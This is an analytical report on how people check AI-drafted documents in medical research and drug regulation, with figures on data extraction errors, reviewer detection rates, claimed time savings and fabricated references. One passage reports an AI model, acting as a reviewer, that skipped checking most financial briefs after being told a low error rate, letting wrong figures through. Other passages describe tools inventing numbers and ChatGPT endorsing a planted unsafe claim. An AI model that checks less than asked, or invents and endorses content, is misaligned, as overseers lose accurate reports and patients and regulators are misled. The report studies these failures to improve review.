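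The results also suggest how much work it would take to compare two complete extractions. The two processes gave matching answers for 77.2% of items, so they differed on about 2,130. Their error rates were 9.0% and 11.0%, so even if they never made errors on the same item, errors could account for differences on at most 20% of items. The answers therefore differed on at least 260 items where neither was counted as wrong. Anyone who compares two extractions has to spend time on harmless differences like these.

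A much smaller experiment had a similar result for draft-first review. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data with and without the output of an AI model called LEADS. With it, their accuracy was 85% instead of 80%, and they averaged 83 seconds per item instead of 114. Two people are too few to show how much most reviewers would gain.

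Some teams add a second human check. For *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions*, Microsoft's Copilot extracted data from 76 publications, one researcher verified the output, and another verified it again. The checks led to changes in the entries for 43 publications. Most of the changes made descriptions consistent or added calculated figures that the articles did not give. The count doesn't include any errors that both researchers missed.

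A second check can be worthwhile even when the first was good. In Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated notes, the doctors who reviewed the transcriptionists' corrected text still halved the clinically significant errors. But the doctors knew what they had meant to say, an advantage that a second researcher working from the same article lacks.

### AI as the second extractor

*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an arrangement closer to independent review. One person extracts the data first, an AI tool extracts them separately in place of a second human extractor, and another person looks only at the differences.

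To see whether AI was good enough for this role, one team had ChatGPT and a research tool called Elicit extract data from 30 articles, then compared the results with data that two people had extracted independently. Each tool made 90 extractions. Elicit found all the relevant data in 80 of them and ChatGPT in 76. Both did best on standard items such as the study's design, and worst on each review's main outcome.

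Seven of the 180 extractions (4%) contained what the researchers call confabulations. In five, the tool gave a number that appears nowhere in the article. In the other two, it mislabelled a real number or did the right calculation with the wrong figures. Only the five invented numbers, just under 3% of extractions, are fabrications in the strict sense.

The argument for having a person extract the data first depends on these errors. If a tool invents a figure and a person has already recorded the correct one, the two answers will differ and someone will check the article. A reviewer who starts from the tool's answer has no such disagreement to prompt them, so they have to suspect the figure on their own. Under the proposed arrangement, a fabrication would mostly waste time, though it could still do harm if the second person settled the disagreement in favour of the AI.

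Having a person and an AI work independently and then comparing their results could also catch the person's omissions. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues found that Elicit extracted more information than a human reviewer for 29.3% of items. Some of that extra information may be useless, but the comparison at least brings it to someone's attention.

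In the same study, Elicit's answer was equal to the human reviewer's for only 20.7% of items, so a person who had to check every difference would look at nearly four fifths of the data. This would remove much of the promised saving unless the tool and the person both used a form strict enough to make their answers comparable, with fields for the number of patients and the unit of measurement instead of a free-text box.

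Helms Andersen and colleagues' arrangement could save at most the second person's extraction, because one person still has to do a full extraction and settle the differences. The AI itself costs little. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, two people took about 32 hours to extract data in duplicate, which would have cost about $520 at the minimum wage. AI took three and a half hours and cost about $4.50.

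Whether the arrangement works depends on the tool. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that ChatGPT made errors in 5.2% of the data. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, had worse results at the UK Health Security Agency with an older model, Llama 3 70B. They considered 68% of its 173 answers acceptable and found major errors in 21% overall and in 42% of those about the outcomes each study measured. A person who compares answers of this quality with a colleague's will mostly be correcting the AI, and may start to dismiss disagreements without reading them.

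None of these studies ran the proposed arrangement from start to finish and measured the errors that remained. Helms Andersen and colleagues also tested only items that the articles reported, so they could not tell how often a tool would invent a missing value, such as the patients' average age, instead of leaving it blank.

### A second model as the checker

Using two models removes most of the human work. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 items from each of eight articles about repeat knee surgery in children and adolescents. Neither model had access to the other's answers. The extraction cost $3.22 in total, and the slower model took 36 minutes.

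Both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 items (82%). According to the abstract, at least one model was fully correct on 365 items (95.1%), but the paper's detailed results add up to 339 (88.3%), which leaves 45 items on which both models gave wrong or incomplete answers.

Altogether, GPT-5.2 fell short on 56 items and Gemini on 58. If their failures were unrelated, both would have fallen short on about eight of the same items (56 × 58 / 384), but they shared 45 failures. The models had the same articles and instructions, and some items were harder than others. Many of the shared failures were minor, such as giving an average without its range. But Vivekanantha and colleagues count 342 items on which the models gave the same response, so a person who looked only at disagreements would have missed at least 27 incomplete responses.

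ChatGPT and Elicit shared fewer errors in Helms Andersen and colleagues' test. Both went wrong on four of the 90 items, compared with the one to two expected if their errors were unrelated. Comparing their answers would have revealed the problem on three of the four, where they gave different wrong answers, but not on the fourth, where both left out the same results from a diabetes trial.

Using four models doesn't solve the problem either. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro extract 22 items from each of 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer for 910 items, and 95.3% of those answers were right once the researchers allowed for differences in wording.

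That left 43 items on which all four models gave the same wrong answer. Judged against the human answer key, each model got between 17% and 20% of all items wrong. If their errors were independent, all four would have been wrong on only about two items, and they would not always have given the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong on some of the 43 items, but it would have to be wrong on nearly all of them for the models' errors to be independent.

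Agreement between the models was a weaker sign of accuracy on items that required more judgement. Under strict scoring, which counts a different wording as an error, unanimous answers were correct 96.6% of the time on simple items but only 38.1% of the time on complex items about a study's methods. The second figure comes from 21 items, and strict scoring understates the models' accuracy. Still, the models rarely agreed on complex items, and a reviewer could not safely skip the ones where they did.

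When all four models gave different answers, at least one was right 96.2% of the time, so a specialist settling the disagreement can usually choose from a short list instead of searching the article from scratch.

Using two models may expose fabrications better than omissions. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, describes a test of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus in which using both models cut fabrications from about 2.5% to 0.25%. Two models that invent a number will seldom invent the same one, so a reviewer can spot the error where their answers differ. If both models overlook the same footnote, they will leave the same blank, and comparing their answers will not reveal the omission.

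A second model can also check the first model's draft for mistakes, as a human checker would. Fox and colleagues' tests on clinical notes suggest that it will be bad at finding omissions, since their LLM checkers were often little better than guessing. Having the second model extract the data afresh may work better, because an item that only one model missed then shows up as a difference between the two extractions.

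Asking a model to check its own work is even cheaper. As of June 2026, the researchers planning the Claude test knew of no evidence that an LLM can reliably find and correct its own extraction errors. They intend to give Claude Sonnet 4.6 a sample of its own answers, some of them wrong, and count how many it corrects. The main part of their test compares Claude and a human checker with an all-human team. They will treat an answer as correct if both teams gave it, so they will not count any mistake that both teams make.

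Running the same model several times is not a substitute for a second opinion, because a model that misreads a table the same way every time will look perfectly reliable. When Simmons and colleagues repeated each extraction ten times, an average of 7.1 answers were identical.

### How much a second reviewer can add

Suppose a document has 40 errors and a reviewer finds a third of them, about the rate at which physicians caught errors in Biro and colleagues' simulation. About 27 errors remain. If a second reviewer works independently and also finds a third of the 40, including a third of those the first reviewer missed, about 18 remain. In general, if *k* independent reviewers each find a proportion *p* of *N* errors, *N*(1 − *p*)ᵏ remain.

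| Detection rate | Left by one reviewer | Left by two | Left by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 26.7 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| 80% | 8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The formula assumes that someone corrects every error that either reviewer finds, and that nobody introduces new ones. By this formula, four reviewers who each detect a third of the errors would do about as well as one who detects 80%. A company whose reviewers are missing most errors may therefore gain more by giving one of them the sources and enough time than by adding reviewers.

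Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors are fairly visible, and each reviewer finds two thirds of them. Neither reviewer would recognise the other 20, perhaps because both learned the same outdated advice. Each reviewer still finds a third of the 40 errors, so testing either one alone would give the same result as before. But together they now miss about 22 errors instead of 18.

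Even if each reviewer catches 80% of errors, the second can add nothing. If both find the same 32 of 40 errors, eight remain, compared with an average of 1.6 if they miss errors independently.

Reviewers with different training are less likely to share blind spots. A statistician might notice that a draft reports the wrong kind of average, and a toxicologist might notice that the liver findings don't fit the dose. This is a reason to choose a second reviewer who knows things the first one doesn't, even if neither could check the whole document alone.

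Deference has a similar effect. A reviewer may assume that a draft is clean because a senior colleague has already corrected it. If this lowers the second reviewer's detection rate from a third to a tenth, 24 errors remain. The first reviewer may also relax, knowing that someone else will check. If each reviewer finds only 18% of the errors in the draft they receive, 27 remain, as many as one careful reviewer working alone would leave.

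These rates are made up, but companies can guard against deference with little effort. They can have both reviewers work from the original draft and hide each reviewer's corrections from the other until both have finished. This won't be enough if reviewers defer to the AI's draft itself, like the physicians in Orson Xu's study who deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. In that case, at least one reviewer has to start from the sources.

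### Estimating the errors nobody found

Independent reviewers can also help a company estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors in a document, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20 errors, or half. If B finds half of all the errors, then B's 15 must be half the total, which is therefore 30:

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

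If two reviewers check a document independently, and one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 30 errors (20 × 15 ÷ 10). Together they found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and count how many fish in the next catch have marks.

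Two people searched Zhou and colleagues' dictated notes for errors, and each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found. If their misses were unrelated, about 5% of all the errors (0.22 × 0.22) would be on neither person's list.

The estimate assumes that the two reviewers work independently on the same version of the document, and that each is no more likely to find an error the other found than one the other missed. It also assumes that everything on their lists is a real error and that someone correctly judges when two comments refer to the same error.

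If some errors are harder to find than others, the estimate will usually be too low. In the example with 20 visible errors and 20 that neither reviewer would recognise, each would find about 13, and about nine would be on both lists. The formula would give a total of 20, because it covers only the errors that the reviewers could recognise. They would have found about 18 between them and would conclude that only two were left, when the true number is 22.

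Copying has the same effect. If B had read A's list first and simply confirmed 15 of its entries, the formula would give 20 × 15 / 15 = 20. A had already found 20, so the document would appear to have no errors left.

The estimate can also be too high. If A checks mainly numbers and B mainly wording, they will find few of the same errors, however thorough they are. If only two errors appear on both lists, the formula gives a total of 150. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If A also listed five harmless phrases as errors and B did not, the estimate would rise from 30 to 37.5.

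Chance also affects the estimate, which depends heavily on the overlap between the two lists. With eight shared errors instead of 10, the estimated number left would have been between 10 and 11; with 12, it would have been two. One short document therefore gives only a rough figure, and a company would do better to combine results from many similar documents.

Reviewers who trained together, use the same checklist and read the same AI draft are likely to overlook the same errors, which makes the estimate of remaining errors too low. If the estimate is high, the listed errors are real, and the reviewers checked the same material, the company should keep looking. A low estimate is weaker evidence, and the company can test it by planting a few errors of the kind it most fears, such as a missing death in a toxicity summary, and checking whether either reviewer finds them.

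## Carrying out the check and counting its time

### Seven steps for one toxicology summary

Suppose an LLM has drafted the IND summary for the earlier example, a 28-day rat study with doses of 10, 30 and 100 mg/kg. The draft reports that liver damage occurred only at 100 mg/kg and healed, and it omits the two rats that died. A toxicologist can check for each kind of fault in a separate step, and should know what the summary ought to contain before opening the draft. Each step leaves a record, so a supervisor can tell later whether the toxicologist did it.

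| Step | Error it targets | Sign that the reviewer skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the versions of the sources and the draft | Accurate statements about an outdated table | The review record gives no version numbers or dates |
| 2. List what must appear, before reading the draft | Omissions | There is no list, or it follows the draft's headings and wording |
| 3. Trace each number to its table | Wrong facts and fabrications | Numbers have no table reference, or the reference leads to another summary |
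| 4. Test each interpretation | Unsupported interpretations | Words such as "reversible" or "unrelated to treatment" have no reason beside them |
| 5. Check the emphasis | Important findings that a reader would overlook | All the corrections are to single words or numbers, and a serious finding is still deep in the text |
| 6. Log the corrections | Corrections that get lost or create new errors | The final text differs from the draft in places the log does not mention |
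| 7. Sign off | Approval of a text that nobody checked | The file changed after the signature |

No study has tested these steps as a set. They are based on the kinds of faults researchers have found in drafts and the ways reviewers miss those faults.

The toxicologist starts by confirming which study report is final, recording its date, and locking the AI draft so that nobody edits it during the check. Laboratories often issue a draft report before the final one. Suppose that a pathologist re-examined the liver slides between the two and added the cases of damage at 30 mg/kg. An LLM working from the draft report would copy its table correctly, and a toxicologist checking the AI draft against the same report would find nothing wrong.

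A reviewer without the original sources can do much less. AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025) describes an outside test of the CSR tool built by Merck (known as MSD outside North America). The testing firm, Resaro, examined one report from a public trial but could not get the original protocol and tables, so it reconstructed them from the finished report. Resaro could find contradictions within the report, but it could not detect a wrong number repeated throughout, because the reconstruction would contain the same error.

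*Listing what must appear.* The toxicologist now reads the study report and writes down what any fair summary must include. Some items come from the rules and the protocol, such as the doses, the number of animals, the dose-formulation analysis and the highest dose that caused no harm. Others come from the results: two deaths, liver damage from 30 mg/kg upwards, and the lack of any observation after the last dose. A dozen lines may be enough. The toxicologist opens the draft only after finishing the list, then marks each item as present, missing or wrong.

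Making the list first helps because nothing in a well-written text shows the reader that something is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several LLMs and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged the possibility of unreported measures. Litvak tested software rather than people, and an LLM scored most of the results, but a toxicologist who starts with the draft faces the same difficulty.

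The toxicologist *traces each number* to the study's tables and checks that the dose group, sex, unit and day match. Checking against the text of the study report is not enough, because its author may also have made a mistake. Words that compare or exclude need checking too. If a draft says "liver damage occurred only at 100 mg/kg", a reviewer who confirms just the figure of 100 will miss any damage at other doses. To check "only", the toxicologist has to read the columns for those doses. Resaro's testers had a category for a similar error, ranking or sorting results inconsistently with the data.

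The toxicologist tests each interpretation by asking what observation would support it and whether the laboratory made that observation. To show that liver damage heals, the laboratory would have had to stop the drug, keep some animals alive and examine their livers later. It did not do this, so the claim must be removed. If the draft had called the two deaths unrelated to treatment, the toxicologist would want a reason, such as an injury from the dosing tube that the pathologist saw at autopsy. This step needs the most expertise because an interpretation may contain no number to look up.

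To check the emphasis, the toxicologist puts the sources aside, reads the summary from start to finish and writes down the three findings that stand out. These should match the most serious items on the list from the second step. If they don't, perhaps because the deaths now appear after a long paragraph on how the laboratory mixed the doses, the text needs rearranging. A colleague who has not read the study may do this better, since the FDA's reviewer will also be new to it.

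The toxicologist logs each correction with the old text, the new text, the source, the kind of error and the harm the error could have done, then checks what else each correction affects. If damage began at 30 mg/kg, for example, the highest dose without harm is at most 10 mg/kg, not 30. The company may have used the old figure in another document to propose a starting dose for human volunteers, and correcting only the summary would leave that mistake in place.

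Measuring how much text changed cannot replace the log. Viswanathan recommends tracking "post-edit distance", the proportion of a draft that differs from the approved version. In the earlier stability study example, correcting 24 months to 23 changes one character out of 117, so the distance is 0.85%. A company using only this figure would think the draft was almost perfect. Viswanathan acknowledges this limitation and combines the distance with scores for accuracy, completeness and other qualities, but the passage still scores 82 out of 100.

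The toxicologist signs the exact version checked and attaches the list and the log to show what the signature covers. If an editor later shortens a sentence, someone compares the two versions and the toxicologist checks the differences, because shortening can change the meaning, for example by turning "no recovery period" into "no recovery".

### Aids for reviewers

Researchers have tested source links, planted errors and prompts that make people stop and think, but mostly in other kinds of work. The advice to use checklists designed to catch AI errors and to keep the drafter separate from the verifier comes from professional experience.

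**Source links** make the third step faster, but there is little evidence that they make the result more accurate. In the data-extraction trial described earlier, they did not reduce errors. Links can also be wrong. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of extracted data and asked an LLM to check it. The LLM found one of ten wrong publication dates and none of the 40 cells with swapped contents, and it cited page numbers to support them. It also gave page numbers for two passages of random text unrelated to the articles.

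Citations seem to be improving. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) summarises an older test on medical documents, in which 50–90% of citations did not fully support their statements, and a newer test in which most did. Longer answers still tended to leave more statements without full support. A toxicologist should therefore open each link rather than assume that the source supports the statement.

**Checklists made for AI errors** were among Joshua Kim's recommendations in his talk to medical writers, reported by their association, AMWA. He suggested that they cover misread source data, wrong definitions of a trial's endpoints and unjustified confidence. This is sensible because a checklist written for human drafts may concentrate on typing errors and inconsistent abbreviations, which LLMs seldom produce. But Kim offers no comparison of reviewers with and without such a list. The closest evidence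 is the earlier study of omissions from hospital summaries, but its doctors had a list of likely omissions for each patient, not a general checklist. A company can build its own checklist from the correction log and should revise it when the model changes.

Kim also advises **separating the drafter from the verifier**. With an AI draft, the drafter is the person who chose the sources, wrote the instructions and accepted the output. That person may repeat a mistake when checking, for example by opening the same outdated study report. The study of dictated notes supports having a dedicated reviewer, but it did not test separation, because it did not compare the transcriptionists with people who checked their own work. A separate verifier also has to learn the study from the beginning.

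**Planted errors** measure how many errors a reviewer catches, and they may also keep the reviewer alert. Airports use planted threats for both purposes. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that software at many airports adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells the screeners how they did. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback.

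Experiments provide good evidence that this helps people find rare things. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. They found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that always contained one, and pointed it out afterwards. But when the students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Eye tracking showed that the students had become better at directing their attention to shapes like the planted ones, but had not examined more of the display.

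If document review works the same way, planting wrong doses will make toxicologists better at finding wrong doses but do little to help them notice when a death has been left out. A company would have to plant every kind of error it wants reviewers to catch, including omissions. It would also have to remove all planted errors before sign-off, or plant them only in copies that can never reach a regulator. Nobody has published a trial of this in regulatory writing, and Drapeau's scheme for using planted errors to qualify reviewers is still a proposal.

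Reviewers score lower when the planted errors are harder to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings overall, but only 29% of those that were off by two points, compared with 55% of those off by four. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A toxicologist who performed like this on a summary with 200 statements, 10 of them wrong, would catch four or five errors and query 19 correct statements. Someone would have to spend time on every query, so a test of reviewers should also count false alarms.

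**Prompts that interrupt the reviewer** have mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, recruited 214 people online to judge AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the AI's plan. A second considered what would happen if a step in the plan changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The first group accepted fewer faulty drafts than the second, but did not do significantly better than the control group.

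A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this. It associates the questions about assumptions with less accurate judgements than no questions. It also shows faulty drafts as easier to judge than sound ones, the reverse of the raw results, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Either way, the published experiment only weakly supports using the prompts. The participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful although they did worse with them, so reviewers' preferences are a poor guide for a company choosing between prompts.

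These prompts asked people to think about the AI's plan but did not make them commit to their own answer. The skin-diagnosis study described earlier gives some evidence that committing first helps. Ghosh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken, though people often found the most effective interventions frustrating. The list in the second step makes the toxicologist commit to a view of the study before reading the draft, and it will probably be unpopular near a deadline.

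### What the published savings measure

A thorough check takes hours, and many claims about the speed of AI drafting leave those hours out. Merck (2025) reports how long it takes to produce a first draft of a clinical study report (CSR) that people have fully reviewed. Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* gives a far more dramatic figure for Novo Nordisk, an Anthropic customer. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, estimates how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients would need. A product manager at the software company Yseop told the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development what the company's customers typically save.

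| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 180 hours to 80 | Merck, which uses the tool and helped build it | Time to a human-reviewed first draft of a CSR |
| "10+ weeks to 10 minutes" | Anthropic, which sells the model | "Producing clinical study documentation" |
| About 30% less time, typically | Yseop, which sells a drafting tool | Drafting a CSR |
| 25–26% fewer edits | University researchers | A prediction from comparing texts, with no timing |

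Merck's figure is the most useful of the company claims because it includes human review. The saving is 100 hours, or 56%. The tool drafts in minutes, so people must spend nearly all of the remaining 80 hours working on the document. But the figure only covers work up to the first draft, and a CSR still needs further review and approval before it reaches a regulator.

Merck also reports half as many errors, ranging from data errors to typographical ones. It doesn't say how many errors either kind of draft contained or how serious they were. If most of the errors in the older drafts were typographical, a tool could halve the total without reducing errors in clinical results. McKinsey publishes the same figures but developed the tool with Merck, so it is not an independent source. Resaro was independent, but the published account of its test gives no error rate.

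The ten-minute figure for Novo Nordisk can't include a proper review. A CSR there can be 300 pages long, which would take ten hours to read at two minutes a page. Anthropic's page also quotes a Novo Nordisk director who says that Claude cut the time spent writing CSRs by 90%, after which people review and approve them. A 90% cut from ten weeks leaves one week, and a 40-hour working week is about 240 times as long as ten minutes. The ten minutes are probably the time the software takes to generate the text, and the 90% may be the saving in writers' time. Anthropic also says that review cycles have halved, but doesn't give their length before or after.

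### Editing replies to patients

Seegmiller and colleagues had LLMs draft replies to patient messages that clinicians had already answered, then used another model to match the drafts to the clinicians' replies sentence by sentence. The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions describing the themes that clinicians usually cover. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but 80% of their text was not in the clinicians' replies. The researchers combined the two measures into a score of 0.26 and concluded that the drafts would reduce clinicians' edits by about 26%.

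The baseline for that reduction is easy to misunderstand. Suppose a clinician wants to send ten sentences, and the AI's draft has 20, of which four are usable. The clinician has to delete 16 and add six, making 22 edits. Deleting the whole draft and writing the reply would take 30, so the usable sentences save 8 edits out of 30, or 27%. But a clinician who starts with a blank page only has to write ten sentences. In this example, the draft saves work only if reading and deleting an unwanted sentence takes less than a quarter of the effort of writing a new one:

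6 + 16*c* < 10, so *c* < 0.25

where *c* is the effort of removing a sentence and writing one counts as 1. Long drafts can therefore cost more time than they save, even when they contain a good part of the answer.

The estimate may be too pessimistic because it counts every difference from one clinician's reply as an edit. Even when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the predicted saving was only 24%. Two sound replies can differ this much, and a clinician might be happy to send a draft worded differently from their own reply. Clinicians who stay close to the draft, as the radiation oncologists did, may save more time than estimated, but they risk keeping things they would not have written and leaving out things they would have.

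The drafts' omissions are harder to defend as a difference of style. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the three smaller models, tested without special instructions or training, did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's reply suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Typing that question takes seconds, but the physician first has to think about the patient, and a draft doesn't speed that up.

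Dartmouth's article warns that editing may take longer than writing, but the researchers didn't time anyone. One of them, the family doctor Tim Burdick, says that colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that clinicians would have to edit less than 30% of a draft to benefit substantially. In a smaller study, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages. They thought drafts from two systems run by their own institution would need less editing than drafts from the records company Epic, but this study didn't measure editing time either.

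### When drafting is half the job

In *A Sentence-Level Assessment Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated Study Summaries*, presented at a conference in Vienna in November 2026, Viji Queen, Alisha and colleagues used AI to summarise 38 published clinical studies. The human effort of producing the first summaries fell by 95.7%, but the total time, including validation by a reviewer, fell by only 47.8%. All the researchers work for MadeAi, which makes the tool, and one is its chief marketing officer. The abstract gives the savings as percentages and does not give the hours.

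Suppose the whole job used to take 100 hours. With AI it takes 52.2, a saving of 47.8 hours. If review took as long as before, the entire saving came from drafting. And if the 95.7% refers to the drafting part of the same 100 hours, drafting used to take

47.8 / 0.957 = 49.9 hours

and review took the other 50.1. Drafting was about half the job, so faster drafting alone can't save more than that half. Drafting now takes 2.1 hours, and an instant draft would raise the total saving only from 47.8% to 49.9%. Review has become 96% of the work.

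However, review time may have changed, and the abstract doesn't give it separately. The result then depends on how the original 100 hours were divided.

| Drafting before | Review before | Drafting with AI | Review with AI | Change in review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 60 hours | 1.7 hours | 50.5 hours | 16% less |
| 50 hours | 50 hours | 2.2 hours | 50.0 hours | None |
| 70 hours | 30 hours | 3.0 hours | 49.2 hours | 64% more |

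If drafting was originally 70% of the job, reviewers now spend far longer on review than before, perhaps because they have to learn about studies they would once have learned about by writing the drafts. If drafting was 40%, the AI drafts were quicker to review. In every case, review with AI takes about half as long as the whole job did without it. This holds even if the 95.7% refers to the total rather than to drafting, since 4.3 hours of drafting would leave 47.9 hours for review.

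Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the law to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 to review someone else's attempt. If an expert reviews every AI draft, the work can't go more than 3.7 times as fast (404/109), even if the drafts appear instantly and are all perfect. OpenAI's announcement had described the models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. The 41 minutes per study that reviewers saved by checking Claude's data extractions, and Merck's 100 hours, are closer to what a company can expect, because both include human checking, which the drafting times in the Weave and Takeda study leave out.

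Time saved also has to be weighed against the errors that reviewers miss. In MadeAi's study, about 13 of the 180 sentences (7.2%) had a critical inaccuracy and about 16 (8.9%) had a critical omission. The abstract doesn't report how many of these the reviewers corrected. If they missed some, part of the 47.8% time saving is time they should have spent checking.

### Pressure on reviewers

For the same 100-hour job, a team with 1,800 hours a year can finish 18 summaries without AI, or 34 with AI and unchanged review. But a manager who has heard that drafting is 95.7% faster may expect more, perhaps 60. That leaves 30 hours for each summary, including about 28 for review, down from 50. The team can meet the target only by cutting review time by 44%, and measures of drafting speed won't show that cut.

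Lijo offers a way to decide whether such a cut is worthwhile. The manager divides the time saved per document by the increase in the proportion of documents that go out with an error. Suppose the shorter review saves 22 hours per summary but lets a serious error through in one more summary out of every ten. The break-even point is 22 / 0.1, or 220 hours per error. If correcting such an error takes longer than that, the faster review loses time overall. A wrong starting dose that leads the FDA to halt a trial would lose far more time than that.

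Lijo applied the same calculation to a published experiment in which consultants worked on a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

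Reviewers may also check less without being told to. Lijo had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review financial briefs, and told it how often the drafter made mistakes. In one set of 40 briefs, 30% contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it caught them all. When told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and nine went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help. The model was following costs written into its instructions, and people may behave differently. Still, a company that repeats a vendor's error rate to its reviewers gives them a reason to check less.

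*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about using AI for safety research, argues that large quantities of AI-written work will push reviewers to hurry and so miss more. The same argument applies to toxicology summaries. Kim similarly complains that in regulatory departments, AI produces text faster than most review processes can handle. Extra documentation can add to the time pressure, because an audit trail detailed enough to be useful can take as long to read as the document itself.

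Judging by Merck's figures, AI can increase the specialist hours needed per day even while reducing the total. The company used to need 180 hours over two to three weeks, or 12 to 18 hours per working day. It now needs 80 hours over three to four days, or 20 to 27 hours per day. If the two sets of figures describe the same work, a team that once needed about two people at a time now needs about three, for a much shorter period. That is manageable for one report, but when several trials finish in the same month, reviewers will either fall behind or rush.

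Anthropic reports that documentation at Novo Nordisk "once took entire departments" and now requires a single user. One user can produce the text, but if the same person chooses the sources, runs the tool and checks the result, the company loses the separate verifier that Kim recommends and the colleague who might have noticed that the two dead rats were missing.

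## Checking references in papers and public reports

References are the easiest part of a document for an outsider to check, because most of the sources are public. The checker has to find out whether the cited work exists, whether its authors, title, journal and date are given correctly, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Software can check the first two, but the third takes someone who understands the work.

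In May 2025, a US government report on children's health claimed that psychotherapy works better than medication for children with mental health problems. A corrected version cited a review by the Amsterdam psychologist Pim Cuijpers. The review is real, and a program could have matched its title and authors to a database in seconds. But Cuijpers told the news outlet NOTUS that it covered only adults. An LLM might also have noticed the word "adults", but the checker has to know that treatments for depression work differently in adolescents to see that the review can't support a claim about them.

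Good references also don't make the rest of a paper safe. Matsubara, Matsubara and Kotani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, had ChatGPT-5 turn notes into a short article on placenta percreta, a life-threatening complication of pregnancy. All nine references were appropriate. But the article also included the claim that well-prepared smaller hospitals could now achieve good results with the surgery, which belongs in specialist centres. The researchers had planted this claim in their notes and left no space for a reference beside it, so someone checking only the references could have missed it. When they asked ChatGPT to confirm that the article was sound, its reply described the wording as "consistent with current thinking". The experiment shows that ChatGPT can repeat a user's dangerous mistake, but it didn't test whether ChatGPT would make that mistake unprompted.

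### How many references are invented

In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) audited about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Their software looked up 97.1 million references by their database identifiers and compared each reference with the record it found. If the two did not match, it searched for the title elsewhere. The researchers found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rates by year.

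In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from a sample of PubMed Central and three servers that host preprints (papers posted before peer review). These searches always miss some real works, so the researchers counted only the rise in missing titles since LLMs came into wide use. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued.

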